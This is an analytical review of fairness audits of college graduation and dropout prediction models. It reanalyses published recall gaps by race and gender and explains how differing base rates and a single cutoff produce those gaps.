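Anderson, Boodhwani and Baker (2019), in *Assessing the Fairness of Graduation Predictions*, studied 14,706 full-time students who entered a large public research university in the southern United States between 2006 and 2012. Their models predicted whether a student would graduate within six years, based on grades, credit hours, financial aid, admission test scores and activities such as athletics up to the end of the first year. The researchers left ethnicity and gender out of the inputs. They trained five types of model on 80% of the students and tested them on the rest, where the AUCs were between 0.80 and 0.81. Like the national study, the article does not give a cutoff.

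Of these students, 46% graduated within six years, while more than two-thirds of the national sample graduated within eight. Graduation rates were 62% for Asian, 45% for white, 44% for Hispanic and 38% for African American students. Half of the women and 42% of the men graduated.

Anderson and colleagues compared false negatives and false positives in each group with those among all other students, treating graduation as the positive outcome. Most differences were under five points, and the researchers described them as generally small. But these differences are not recall gaps, because the researchers divided the errors by all the students in a group instead of only by those who graduated.

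The smallest groups show that the false negative rates were calculated over all students tested, not only graduates. With the support vector machine, the rate for Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students was 3.6 points below everyone else's. The dataset had only 22 such students, with a handful in the test set. If none of them had this error, everyone else's rate was 3.6%. The rate for American Indian students was 5.5 points above everyone else's, which makes it 9.1%, or one in eleven. The dataset has only 12 American Indian graduates, and roughly a fifth of them, two or three students, would have been in the test set. The eleven must therefore be all the American Indian students tested.

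Dividing each of these rates by the group's graduation rate gives graduate recall, and a similar step gives dropout recall. The table shows both for two of the five models. The calculation assumes that the groups graduated at the same rates in the test set as in the full data, which Anderson and colleagues tried to ensure when they split the students.

| | Graduate recall, random forest | Graduate recall, logistic regression | Dropout recall, random forest | Dropout recall, logistic regression |
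|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 92% | 95% | 69% | 66% |
| Asian | 91% | 92% | 58% | 61% |
| Hispanic | 82% | 89% | 76% | 74% |
| African American | 80% | 90% | 81% | 76% |
| Women | 89% | 94% | 71% | 69% |
| Men | 87% | 89% | 73% | 70% |

With the random forest, graduate recall was about 10 points lower for Hispanic students than for white students and 12 points lower for African American students. These gaps are slightly larger than those in the national sample. With around 160 African American graduates in the test set, the 95% interval for the 12-point gap is 6 to 19 points. Changing only the algorithm, to logistic regression, reduced both gaps to about five points. The logistic regression also ranked students slightly better, with an AUC of 0.807 against 0.800 for the random forest.

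The original tests found no significant difference for African American students in any model. When few members of a group graduate, errors that affect a small share of the group can affect a large share of its graduates, and the researchers' counting method hides this.

Overall accuracy was again similar. Calculated from both kinds of error, the random forest's accuracy was between 78% and 80% for each of the four racial groups.

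Anderson and colleagues were more concerned about students the model wrongly expected to graduate, because the university planned to use the predictions for advising. The rate of these errors was 2.9 to 4.3 points higher for white students than for everyone else in all five models, the most consistent result of the audit. The two studies found errors in the same directions, but Gándara and colleagues stressed the harm to Black and Hispanic graduates, while Anderson and colleagues stressed the harm to white students who leave.

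### One model for everyone, or one for each group

If a model works worse for a minority because the majority dominates the training data, training a separate model on the minority's records might help. Anderson and colleagues tried this for every group and compared the AUCs on the same test students. The figures below are for logistic regression.

| | Model trained on everyone | Model trained on the group alone |
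|---|---|---|
| White | 0.802 | 0.800 |
| Asian | 0.766 | 0.710 |
| Hispanic | 0.819 | 0.798 |
| African American | 0.830 | 0.805 |
| Women | 0.816 | 0.812 |
| Men | 0.794 | 0.792 |

Training separate models did not help any of these groups. Across all five algorithms, Anderson and colleagues found only one difference larger than the margin of error, and in that case the separate model did worse for Asian students. A model for one group learns from far fewer students, and the two most important predictors, grades and credit hours, seem to work similarly for all groups. The researchers warn that the result may be specific to those two predictors.

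The common model also ranked graduates above leavers at least as well among African American students as among white students, so poorer ranking does not explain African American students' lower graduate recall at this university. However, comparing AUCs cannot show whether separate models would have changed the recall gaps.

Hutt, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating fairness and generalizability in models predicting on-time graduation from college applications*, reached a similar conclusion with very different data. They used 41,359 college applications from across the United States to predict graduation within four years, with inputs that included test scores, school achievement, extracurricular activities, work experience and the college's graduation rate. They used a statistical method to group applicants with similar social backgrounds into five classes, instead of comparing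 racial groups. Random forests trained and tested on one class at a time reached AUCs between 0.629 and 0.694. A single model trained on all applicants did 6 to 10 percent better on each class.

Those AUCs are well below the 0.80 that Anderson and colleagues reached. An application contains no college grades, and graduating in exactly four years is a stricter outcome. Hutt and colleagues also found similar ABROCA values for all five classes, but recall could still differ between them. Because the classes combine several background variables, the results also don't show how the model performed for Black applicants or for women.

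### Audits since 2024

Newer research has added many prediction models but little evidence about racial gaps in recall when predicting graduation. Yáñez, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Graduation Prediction in Higher Education*, reviewed 25 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most used data from a single institution and did little to test their models on students elsewhere. The reviewers call for checks on how such models perform for different groups of students as well as overall. Gándara and Anahideh's 2025 article brought the racial gaps to a wider audience, but its figures come from the same 2002 survey. The most recent students in either racial comparison above entered university in 2012.

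*Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024) compares prediction models with Denmark's existing college admissions criteria. Overall, the two were about equally fair across students' backgrounds as measured by ABROCA, though some of the models were fairer by nativity and socioeconomic status.

The largest recent audit with completion as the positive outcome is the Ontario study by McConvey and colleagues. It used 168,550 records of entering students from data for 2008 to 2023 and held out 42,138 for testing. All 46 inputs were available at enrollment, so unlike the national model, this one used no grades from the student's current college program. The researchers trained separate models for domestic and international students, as the college does.

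The researchers could not run their tests on the college's own system, so they built a replica with the same general type of algorithm. They do not expect its exact error rates to apply to a vendor's product. The college's demographic data cover age, gender, residency, funding source and first-generation status but not race, so the study cannot update the American findings on Black and Hispanic students. It can compare women and men, which most of the American studies do not.

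### What is known about women

Among the American audits, only the one by Anderson and colleagues allows an estimate of graduate recall for women. The calculation above gives women higher graduate recall than men in all five of its models, by about two points with the random forest, three with the decision tree and five with the three linear models. For the logistic regression, the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 8 points in women's favor. For the random forest, it runs from about 1 point in men's favor to 6 in women's, so recall may not differ in that model. The original tests found a significant difference only for the linear models, in which men had more false negatives.

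Dropout recall was one to three points lower for women than for men in the two models in the table, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If the gap is real, advisers using these models would miss a slightly larger share of the women who drop out than of the men.

More recently, McConvey, Das and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they audited a replica of the early warning system at Centennial College in Ontario, Canada. The system flagged men too often, including many who went on to succeed, which lowered graduate recall for men. It also failed to flag women at comparable risk, including some who needed help.

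The national study by Gándara and colleagues cannot confirm or contradict this because it analyzed only race. Anahideh and colleagues had earlier said that their method could be extended to gender. Hutt and colleagues used social background as a whole, which does not isolate gender.

It is unknown whether women's advantage in graduate recall holds across American universities, because the only estimate comes from one institution and from students who entered at least 14 years ago. It is also unknown whether the advantage holds for women of every racial group. Anderson and colleagues compared ethnicity and gender only separately, which could hide low recall for Black or Hispanic women. Recall for students who are neither women nor men is unknown too. In the Ontario data, they share a category with students who declined to answer and those whose gender the college never recorded. That category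 has 154 students, about 39 of whom would fall in the test set, too few to measure recall with any precision.

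## Gaps found in models that flag students likely to drop out or fail

Developers of early warning systems usually count leaving or failing as the positive outcome, because advisers want to find the students at risk of either. For models that predict course grades, recall is the share of students with low grades whom the model flagged. The gaps often run in opposite directions for women and URM students. In several American audits, among students who left or did poorly, the model flagged a larger share of URM students than of other students, but a smaller share of women than of men.

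### Leaving within a year at a large public university

*Testing AI fairness in predicting college dropout rate* (Fleischman, 2021) describes the study by Yu and colleagues as the largest audit of a college AI system up to that time. The study covers 93,457 students on campus and 24,198 in fully online programs, at a university that admits 86% of its applicants. Online students were 27 years old on average and 77% studied part-time, compared with about 20 years old and 13% part-time on campus. The researchers trained a separate model for each population and tested both on the students who entered in fall 2018.

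The article's overall dropout rates, 16.9% on campus and 40.7% online, are averages over all entry years. The rate among the students tested follows from the published results, because accuracy is the average of the two recalls, weighted by how many students leave and how many return:

dropout rate = (recall for returning students − accuracy) / (recall for returning students − dropout recall)

This gives (89.1 − 83.9) / (89.1 − 54.1), or 14.9%, on campus and 43.7% online. The counts below are estimates from these rates.

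| Students who entered in fall 2018 | On campus | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 14,275 | 6,939 |
| Left within a year | about 2,100 | about 3,050 |
| Leavers flagged | about 1,150 | about 2,050 |
| Leavers missed | about 950 | about 1,000 |
| Returning students flagged | about 1,300 | about 700 |
| Dropout recall | 54.1% | 67.3% |
| Recall for returning students | 89.1% | 82.4% |

Fewer than half of the students flagged on campus actually left, compared with three-quarters of those flagged online. The on-campus model also looks weaker than the article suggests because the dropout rate was lower on campus. A rule predicting that everyone would return would have been right about 85.1% of the students tested, not 83.1%. The model was right about 83.9%, slightly worse than that rule, although it found more than half of the students who left.

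The next table gives the dropout rates of the groups that Yu and colleagues compared.

| Left within a year | On campus | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Women / men | 14.0% / 15.6% | 40.7% / 49.5% |
| URM / other students | 16.8% / 13.7% | 46.6% / 42.4% |
| First-generation / other students | 17.9% / 13.5% | 43.7% / 44.1% |
| High / low financial need | 17.0% / 12.8% | 45.8% / 40.5% |

Yu and colleagues show the recall gaps between these groups only in a bar chart, without exact values. Dropout recall was higher for URM students than for others, but the model also wrongly flagged a larger share of the URM students who returned. For the other three attributes, the text does not state which group had higher recall. Among on-campus students, men, first-generation students and students with high financial need dropped out more often, and groups with higher dropout rates usually have higher dropout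 recall when the same cutoff applies to everyone.

The text states that the on-campus model was unfair on all four attributes, especially in recall, which allows a rough estimate of the size of the gaps. If women made up the same share of the 2018 entrants as of earlier ones, about 950 women and 1,150 men in the test group left. A 95% interval for the difference in their recall would extend a little over four percentage points either side. The chart's error bars are 95% intervals, so if the researchers based their judgment on them, the gap between women and men was at least about four points. The same calculation for URM status gives almost the same minimum.

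### Whether it helps to tell the model about race and gender

Yu and colleagues trained each model with and without gender, underrepresented minority (URM) status, first-generation status and financial need as inputs. For both algorithms they used, removing these inputs changed dropout recall by at most 0.2 points and did not significantly change the recall gaps.

They tested two possible reasons. The first was that these attributes barely predict dropout at this university. A model that used only the four attributes, in every combination, scored 0.006 on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing from the average. The second was that the remaining inputs already reveal a student's group. This was partly true of gender, which scored 0.159 online and 0.187 on campus, but not of the other three attributes. René Kizilcec, the senior author, told Fleischman that the team had expected the model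 to become less accurate without the attributes. He said that any gender or racial gap in dropout was negligible compared with characteristics such as earlier grades.

Adding the attributes slightly changed the order in which the model ranked students by risk, but not enough to change many flags. On campus, first-generation students moved down the list by 62 places on average and other students moved up by 27, out of 14,275. Online, students with high financial need moved down by 60 places and others moved up by 105, out of 6,939. In general, groups with higher dropout rates moved down and groups with lower rates moved up. Without the attributes, the models had apparently overstated the risk of the groups with higher dropout rates a little.

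Yu and colleagues recommend including the attributes, partly because of this slight improvement and partly because leaving them out could be seen as a "colorblind" approach that preserves existing inequality. *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, published in 2023, concludes instead that universities do more for fairness by using demographic data to check a model than by using it as an input. The recall figures barely changed, so they do not settle the question. They also come from a university where group dropout rates differed by only a few percentage points, and Yu and colleagues expect the attributes to matter more where the differences are larger. In the multiverse analysis by Tang and colleagues, leaving race out reduced the racial difference in errors in some versions of the model.

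### Computer engineering students in Europe

*Predicting Early Dropout* (Karimi-Haghighi, Hernández-Leo and colleagues, 2021) used much less information. Its model for computer engineering students at an unnamed European university had only what the university knew at enrollment: gender, age, nationality, high school type and location, and admission grade. The researchers trained it on 409 students who entered between 2009 and 2013 and tested it on 258 who entered in 2014, 2016 and 2017. Of all 667 students, 43% did not return for a second year. The AUC was 0.77 for dropout and 0.78 for a broader outcome that also counted students who failed at least four of their 12 first-year subjects.

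The abstract reports that the chance of missing a student who drops out is similar across groups, but that false alarm rates differ. Both claims are based on average predicted risk, without a cutoff. The generalized false negative rate is one minus the average risk assigned to students who left. If three students who left had predicted risks of 80%, 60% and 40%, the rate would be 40%, although a 50% cutoff would miss only one of them. The generalized false positive rate is the average risk assigned to students who stayed.

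The table shows these averages for the calibrated version of the dropout model.

| | Average predicted risk, students who left | Average predicted risk, students who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 49% | 44% |
| Men | 67% | 45% |
| Foreign students | 74% | 61% |
| Nationals | 66% | 42% |
| Lower admission grade | 76% | 58% |
| Higher admission grade | 50% | 37% |

These figures do not support the abstract's claim of similar miss rates. Women who left had an average predicted risk 18 points lower than men who left, and almost the same as women who stayed. The AUC was 0.57 for women and 0.75 for men, so the model barely separated women who would leave from women who would stay. The claim fits the uncalibrated version better, since the gap there was smaller, with average risks of 16% for women who left and 27% for men who left.

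Foreign students, 12% of the total, are the closest this study comes to a minority group. The model gave them higher risks than nationals whether they left or stayed, so a single cutoff would catch more of the foreign students who left and wrongly flag more of those who stayed. Students with lower admission grades likewise got higher risks than those with higher grades whether they left or stayed, and the gap was larger among those who left.

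There are two reasons to treat these results with caution. First, women made up 9% of the students, so the test set probably contained about 23 women, of whom perhaps ten left. The researchers added synthetic records of women to the training data, but this cannot make the test more precise. Second, the gap moved when they predicted the broader outcome of leaving or failing. Women and men who left or failed had the same average predicted risk (77%), but among students who did neither, the average was 64% for women and 47% for men. With so few women, a different outcome for a handful of them can move a gap from one of these groups to the other.

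The second reason is that the model may not have been calibrated for the students it was tested on. In a calibrated model the average predicted risk equals the dropout rate. It follows that

dropout rate = FP / (FP + FN),

where FP and FN are the two generalized error rates. For the whole test set these were 0.42 and 0.36, which implies a dropout rate of 54%. Either the later students left much more often than the 43% in the full data, or the model overstated their risk.

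### Above-median course grades

Other audits examine models that predict grades in single courses. Universities use such predictions to offer help early, but the models' recall figures do not measure dropout recall, because a student can get a poor grade and still graduate.

Lee and Kizilcec (2020), in *Evaluation of Fairness Trade-offs in Predicting Student Success*, used university records to predict whether a student would earn the median grade or better in a course. Unlike the other studies here, they treated success as the positive class. The model was biased by race and gender on two of the three fairness measures they considered, and it performed worse for underrepresented minority (URM) students than for white and Asian students.

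### Low grades in introductory physics

In *Extending Machine Learning to Predict Unbalanced Physics Course Outcomes*, DeVore, Yang and Stewart (2020) studied all 7,184 students who completed a first physics course for scientists and engineers at a large eastern US university between 2000 and 2018. Of these students, 18% were women and 388 were underrepresented minority (URM) students. One model predicted whether a student would get a C, D or F, as 37% did, and another predicted whether a student would get a D or F, as 12% did. The models' inputs included college grades, credit hours, high school grades and test scores.

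The cutoff mattered most for the rarer outcome, a D or F. Both models were random forests, in which each decision tree votes on the student's grade. By default, half the trees must vote for a D or F before the model flags a student, and this rule caught only 20% of the students who got one. When DeVore and colleagues lowered the requirement to 30% of the trees, recall rose to 46%, and 45% of the flagged students did get a D or F.

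*Using Machine Learning to Identify the Most At-Risk Students in Physics Classes* (Yang, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) applies the same approach to the same students but adds withdrawals to the D and F grades. It also covers 926 students at a western university where 43% of the class were URM students. The table gives recall for each low-grade outcome.

| Model and outcome | All students | Women | URM | First-generation |
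|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeVore and colleagues: C, D or F | 69% | 61% | 78% | 67% |
| DeVore and colleagues: D or F | 46% | 39% | 46% | 45% |
| Yang and colleagues, eastern university: D, F or withdrawal | 43% | 38% | 48% | 44% |
| Yang and colleagues, western university: D, F or withdrawal | 37% | 40% | 41% | 45% |

DeVore and colleagues' abstract swaps two of these figures, giving 67% for URM students and 78% for first-generation students. The paper's detailed results and discussion support the order in the table.

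Comparing a group with the column for all students understates the gap, because that column includes the group. Without the women, recall for students with a C, D or F is about 70%, so the gap between men and women is about 9 points. Recall for URM students was about 10 points higher than for everyone else, whose recall was about 68%.

The gaps reverse for students who earned an A or B. The model correctly left 87% of the women and about 78% of the men unflagged, but only 66% of URM students compared with about 81% of others. It was more likely to find URM students heading for a low grade than other such students, but it also wrongly flagged about a third of the URM students who earned an A or B.

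The two teams share members but judged these differences by different standards. DeVore and colleagues divided the spread across 200 random resamples by the square root of 200, so almost any difference counted as real. Yang and colleagues compared the differences with the spread itself and concluded that the model was about equally accurate for underrepresented students. In their main sample, the result for women differed from the result for all students by five points, which was also the spread for women.

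Resampling, like repeated random splits, does not add new students, so the standard that Yang and colleagues used is closer to the truth. Over the whole period, 414 women received a C, D or F, and even a test on all of them would give a 95% interval of about 4 to 15 points for the gap between women and men. Only 120 women received a D or F. For them the gap is about 8 points, with an interval from about 1 point in women's favor to 17 in men's. For the 181 URM students with a C, D or F, the interval is about 3 to 15 points in their favor. So in the first physics model the gaps for women and URM students are probably real, while the gap for women with a D or F could be due to chance.

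### Training on women or URM students alone

Since four in five students in the physics data were men, the model might have learned men's patterns better. To test this, DeVore and colleagues removed men at random from the training data until the numbers of men and women were closer. The gap of about 10 points in recall for low grades hardly changed.

They then trained a separate model for each group. The table gives each group's recall with the model trained on all students and with the model trained only on that group.

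| | C, D or F: trained on everyone | C, D or F: trained on the group | D or F: trained on everyone | D or F: trained on the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 61% | 66% | 39% | 41% |
| URM students | 78% | 73% | 46% | 35% |
| First-generation students | 67% | 65% | 45% | 37% |

DeVore and colleagues concluded that most of the differences remained. The differences for the C, D or F outcome did shrink. Women went from 8 points below the figure for all students to 3 points below, and URM students went from 9 points above it to 4 points above. But the women's model found more low grades mostly by flagging more women. It left 83% of the women who earned an A or B unflagged, down from 87%, and its overall accuracy fell from 78% to 77%. For URM students, accuracy fell from 72% to 69%.

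Separate training therefore did not produce a better model for either group, which agrees with Anderson and colleagues' result for graduation. A separate cutoff for women could probably have had much the same effect as the women's model. DeVore and colleagues suspect that the university's records lack something that would predict these students' grades, such as homework scores or confidence in their own ability. Bird and colleagues also pointed to less informative records for Black students in Virginia's community colleges.

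Yang and colleagues had homework and test scores for 1,683 more recent students at the eastern university. Adding these scores to the university's records raised recall for students who got a D or F or withdrew from 50% before the course began to 56% in week 2 and 68% in week 8. They did not report these figures by gender or race, so it is unknown whether the extra data would narrow the gaps.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

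Choi and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent estimate from outside the United States. Their model of Portuguese students had a dropout recall about six points lower for women than for men. The interval for that gap includes zero and is close to the interval for a D or F in the physics course.

The 2026 audit of a replica of the early warning system at Centennial College in Ontario found a gap in the same direction. A university relying on either model would probably reach a smaller share of the women who were about to leave than of the men.

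Neither dataset records race, so these audits cannot test whether the higher recall for URM students in the American models also occurs elsewhere. Tang and colleagues (2025) measured racial differences in predictions of first-year return in the United States, but they used equalized odds, which does not separate recall for dropouts from recall for returning students.

### Why findings for women differ between studies

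The table compares women and men in the audits where this is possible. The graduation figures in the last row come from Anderson and colleagues' random forest, with not graduating as the positive outcome.

| Model and outcome | Share with the outcome, women / men | Recall for the outcome, women / men |
|---|---|---|
| Physics course, C, D or F | 33% / 38% | 61% / 70% |
| Physics course, D or F | 9% / 12% | 39% / 47% |
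| Not graduating within six years, southern US | 50% / 58% | 71% / 73% |

In all three rows, women had the outcome less often and the model found a smaller share of those who did. The western physics course fits this pattern in reverse. Women there had a lower average grade than men, 2.21 compared with 2.39, and recall for low grades was slightly higher for women than for the whole class. The difference in outcome rates does not explain the size of the recall gap, because that difference was larger for graduation than for physics grades, yet the recall gap was much smaller.

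The field of study may explain part of this. In the eastern physics course, women had the same average math test percentile as men but better high school grades (3.94 vs. 3.66) and college grades (3.38 vs. 3.14). College grades were by far the most important input, so the model would tend to assign a lower risk to a woman heading for a C than to a man heading for a C. In the western course, women's and men's college grades were almost the same (3.13 and 3.09), and women had lower math scores. Women who choose a subject where they are a small minority may have unusually strong records, and a model trained on the whole class would then underestimate their risk more than it would in a university-wide population. No audit has tested this by comparing women's recall across subjects at one university.

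Sample size explains much of the rest. The largest difference between women and men, 18 points in average predicted risk, comes from the European computer engineering students, whose test set included perhaps ten women who left. If dropout recall is around 50%, it takes about 530 leavers of each gender to distinguish a six-point gap from chance. Two of the audits tested on that many: the graduation study by Anderson and colleagues, where the gap was about two points, and the study by Yu and colleagues, whose gaps between women and men appear only in the chart.

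## How different graduation rates and one cutoff produce a recall gap

In the audits so far, the group with more dropouts or low grades has usually had higher recall for that outcome and lower recall for success. This pattern can arise even if no score is wrong, whenever two groups graduate at different rates and a university applies one cutoff to both.

### Correct scores, unequal recall

Suppose a model gives every student a score of 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, and the scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, so 30% of the students who score 0.3 graduate, as do 60% of those who score 0.6 and 90% of those who score 0.9. The university flags everyone who scores below 0.5.

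| Score | Group A: students | Graduate | Leave | Group B: students | Graduate | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (flagged) | 20 | 6 | 14 | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 69 | 31 | 100 | 57 | 43 |

Graduate recall is higher in group A (63/69, or 91%) than in group B (45/57, or 79%), but dropout recall is lower in group A (14/31, or 45%) than in group B (28/43, or 65%).

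The gap arises because group B has twice as many students with a score of 0.3 as group A. In both groups, 30% of these students graduate, so group B has 12 flagged graduates and group A has six. Group B also has fewer graduates overall, so those 12 are a larger share of them. Moving the cutoff does not help. If the university flagged everyone below 0.75, graduate recall would be 65% in group A and 47% in group B. The model ranks students about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.79 in group A and 0.78 in group B.

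### What different base rates rule out

To derive how graduate recall and dropout recall depend on the base rate, let p be the share of a group that graduates and r its graduate recall. Let v be the precision of graduation predictions, meaning the share of students predicted to graduate who do. Let m be the share of leavers the model fails to flag, which is one minus dropout recall.

In a group of N students, the model correctly predicts graduation for Npr. These students make up a share v of everyone predicted to graduate, so the model wrongly predicts graduation for Npr(1 − v)/v others. Dividing by the N(1 − p) students who leave gives

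m = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × r.

For group A, this is 2.23 × 0.27 × 0.91, or 55%, which matches the 17 of its 31 leavers the model did not flag.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Reporters had found that the score wrongly labeled Black defendants high risk more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that a high-risk label was equally precise for both groups. The identity shows that both claims could be true, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data from Broward County, Florida, reoffended. When precision is equal and base rates differ, the ratio of m to r must differ, so the groups cannot have both equal graduate recall and equal dropout recall unless the model's positive predictions are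 never wrong.

The identity holds for any yes-or-no prediction, but it does not prove that every calibrated score has a recall gap, because a calibrated score's precision can differ between groups at the same cutoff. In the example, precision is 79% in group A and 75% in group B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They asked when a score can be calibrated in both groups while graduates have the same average score in both groups and leavers do too. Let g be the average score of graduates and l the average score of leavers. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its graduation rate, so

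pg + (1 − p)l = p, which rearranges to l = p(1 − g + l).

If g and l are the same in two groups with different values of p, the equation can hold for both only when 1 − g + l is zero. Then l is 0 and g is 1, so the model predicts perfectly. Without perfect prediction, all three conditions can hold only if the groups graduate at the same rate. In the example, graduates' scores average 0.77 in group A and 0.68 in group B, and leavers' scores average 0.51 in group A and 0.43 in group B.

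The theorem applies to human judgments as well as algorithms. It also implies that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or predictions are nearly perfect. But it concerns average scores, so a calibrated model could still happen to have equal graduate recall across groups at one cutoff.

A university can also equalize recall by setting a different cutoff for each group, but this can make positive predictions less accurate for one of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score used for two groups, in which 50% and 30% have the outcome. With a common cutoff of 0.5, recall is 72% in the first group and 47% in the second. Lowering the second group's cutoff to 0.3 raises its recall to 73% and also equalizes the false positive rates at 27%. By the identity above, a positive prediction is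 then correct 73% of the time in the first group and 54% of the time in the second.

Groups with different graduation rates can have equal recall at a single cutoff. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which graduates have the same kinds of records in both groups, and so do leavers. A model that does not use group membership then gives graduates the same distribution of scores in both groups, and likewise leavers, so recall is equal for each outcome. The scores are not calibrated within each group, however, because students with a score of 0.6 graduate less often in the group with the lower graduation rate. Of the six kinds of group difference the paper considers, only this one guarantees equal recall for the best possible model. Different graduation rates therefore lead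 to a recall gap only if the scores reflect them, either through race itself or through inputs such as test scores.

### Why the spread of scores matters

Two groups can graduate at the same rate and still have different recall. Suppose groups C and D also have 100 students each, with the same three calibrated scores and the same cutoff of 0.5.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Students scoring 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 | 10, 80 and 10 | 40, 20 and 40 |
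| Graduate | 60 | 60 |
| Graduate recall | 95% | 80% |
| Dropout recall | 18% | 70% |
| AUC | 0.61 | 0.80 |

Most students in group C score 0.6, so the model predicts that nearly everyone in the group will graduate and misses most of those who leave. Scores in group D are more spread out, and the model flags 40 students there, 12 of whom graduate.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, explain that a group's base rate determines the average of its correct scores, while the inputs determine their spread. Informative inputs move scores toward 0 and 1, and uninformative ones leave them close to the group's average. Group D's graduate recall is lower even though the model has better information about its students.

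Corbett-Davies and Goel built a model of violent reoffending using the Broward County data. Its AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, but it wrongly classified far more Black defendants as high risk. They then made the scores of Black defendants less informative by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average score. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants fell to 0.57, barely better than chance. A recall gap therefore does not show that a model has worse information about the group with lower recall, and closing the gap does not show that the information has improved.

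### Testing the explanation on the national data

Gándara and colleagues published enough data on their national sample to calculate precision for each group. Among white students, 71.8% earned a degree, and the random forest correctly predicted a degree for 88% of these graduates (its graduate recall), or 63.2% of all white students. It also wrongly predicted a degree for 65% of the 28.2% who did not earn one, or 18.4% of all white students. Precision is therefore 63.2/(63.2 + 18.4), or between 77% and 78%. The last column gives the precision of the flags, calculated the same way.

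| | Earned a degree | Predictions of a degree that were right | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 72% | 78% | 53% |
| Asian | 73% | 78% | 63% |
| Black | 56% | 76% | 74% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 83% | 66% |

The inputs are rounded, so these figures could be off by a point or two. Precision is almost the same for white and Black students, but their graduation rates differ by 16 points, so by Chouldechova's identity their error rates have to differ, and they do. Flags are right more than half the time in every group, as they must be if the scores are calibrated and the cutoff is 50%.

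The size of the gaps is a harder test. Suppose that scores are calibrated, and that the evidence behind them follows a bell curve for graduates and another for leavers, with the two averages d standard deviations apart in every group. Then, for a cutoff c,

graduate recall = Φ(d/2 + [L(p) − L(c)]/d)

dropout recall = Φ(d/2 − [L(p) − L(c)]/d)

where L(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x) and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The next table uses d = 1, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, and a cutoff of 50%, the one the researchers probably used. Only the graduation rate varies between groups.

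| | Graduate recall, expected / reported | Dropout recall, expected / reported | Predicted to earn a degree, expected / reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 92% / 88% | 33% / 35% | 85% / 84% |
| Asian | 93% / 94% | 31% / 27% | 86% / 89% |
| Black | 77% / 81% | 60% / 67% | 60% / 60% |
| Hispanic | 85% / 79% | 48% / 72% | 73% / 61% |

Graduation rates alone reproduce the results for white, Asian and Black students fairly well. The gap in graduate recall between white and Black students is 7 points, smaller than the expected 15, so no other cause that lowers Black students' recall is needed to explain it.

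This explanation fails for Hispanic students. They graduate more often than Black students, so the model should miss fewer of their graduates, but it missed slightly more. It also predicted a degree for 61% of them instead of the expected 73%. Changing d does not help, since no value gives Hispanic students an expected graduate recall below 85%. The two-point difference in graduate recall between Hispanic and Black students could be due to chance, but the difference between 48% and 72% in dropout recall is too large to be. Even if the data included only 83 Hispanic leavers, the 95% interval around 72% would run from 62% to 81%.

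If the model's scores were too low for Hispanic students, it would flag more of their graduates and more of their leavers, which would explain both errors. The article does not report calibration or AUC by group, so its figures cannot confirm this.

Different graduation rates also cannot explain the recall results in the six-year graduation study by Anderson and colleagues. White and Hispanic students graduated at almost the same rate, but the random forest's graduate recall was 10 points lower for Hispanic students. Asian students graduated much more often than white students, but the two groups had about the same graduate recall.

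### What the explanation predicts for women

Where women drop out less often than men, using one cutoff for both should give women lower dropout recall and higher graduate recall. The same formulas can be used to calculate the size of these gaps. The next table uses values of d and c that match the recall reported for men, or for all students where an audit does not report enough about men. Only the outcome rate then differs between women and men.

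| Model and outcome | Share with the outcome, women / men | Expected shortfall in women's recall | Reported shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics course, C, D or F | 33% / 38% | 6 points | 9 points |
| Physics course, D or F | 9% / 12% | 9 points | 8 points |
| Not graduating within six years, random forest | 50% / 58% | 6 points | 2 points |
| Leaving within a year, on campus | 14.0% / 15.6% | 4 points | shown only in a chart |
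| Leaving within a year, online | 40.7% / 49.5% | 9 points | shown only in a chart |

All three reported gaps are in the expected direction. The expected values for the two physics models lie well within the 95% intervals given earlier, so different outcome rates are enough to explain those gaps. The gap in the six-year graduation model is smaller than expected. That model's recall for graduates is also consistent with the explanation. It is 2 points higher for women, and the formulas give 3 or 4.

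The table also shows why the difference in outcome rates alone is a poor guide to the size of the recall gap. A 3-point difference in a rare outcome, such as a D or F, affects recall more than an 8-point difference in an outcome that about half the students have, because the formulas depend on odds.

For the on-campus students in Yu and colleagues' study, the expected 4-point gap is close to the minimum estimated from their results. This is weak support, because their text does not give the direction of the gap.

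The European computer engineering model is a clear exception. Karimi-Haghighi and colleagues report that 41% of women and 43% of men dropped out, a difference too small to matter. But women who left had a much lower average predicted risk than men who left. If the scores had been calibrated for each gender, the average risks would imply that 46% of the women and 58% of the men in the test set left. Either the students in the test set differed greatly from the full group or the scores were miscalibrated for at least one gender. With so few women in the test set, chance could also account for much of the gap.

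### Telling this cause from the others

An analyst can separate the effect of graduation rates from other causes by comparing the groups' calibration, their AUC, and their graduate recall at matched cutoffs. To match the cutoffs, the analyst sets one for each group so that the model misses the same share of dropouts in each group.

| Cause of the gap | Actual graduation rate at the same score | AUC | Graduate recall at matched cutoffs |
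|---|---|---|---|
| Different graduation rates and one cutoff | Same in both groups | Similar | Similar |
| Scores too low for one group | Higher in that group | Similar | Similar |
| Less informative records for one group | Can be the same | Lower in that group | Lower in that group |

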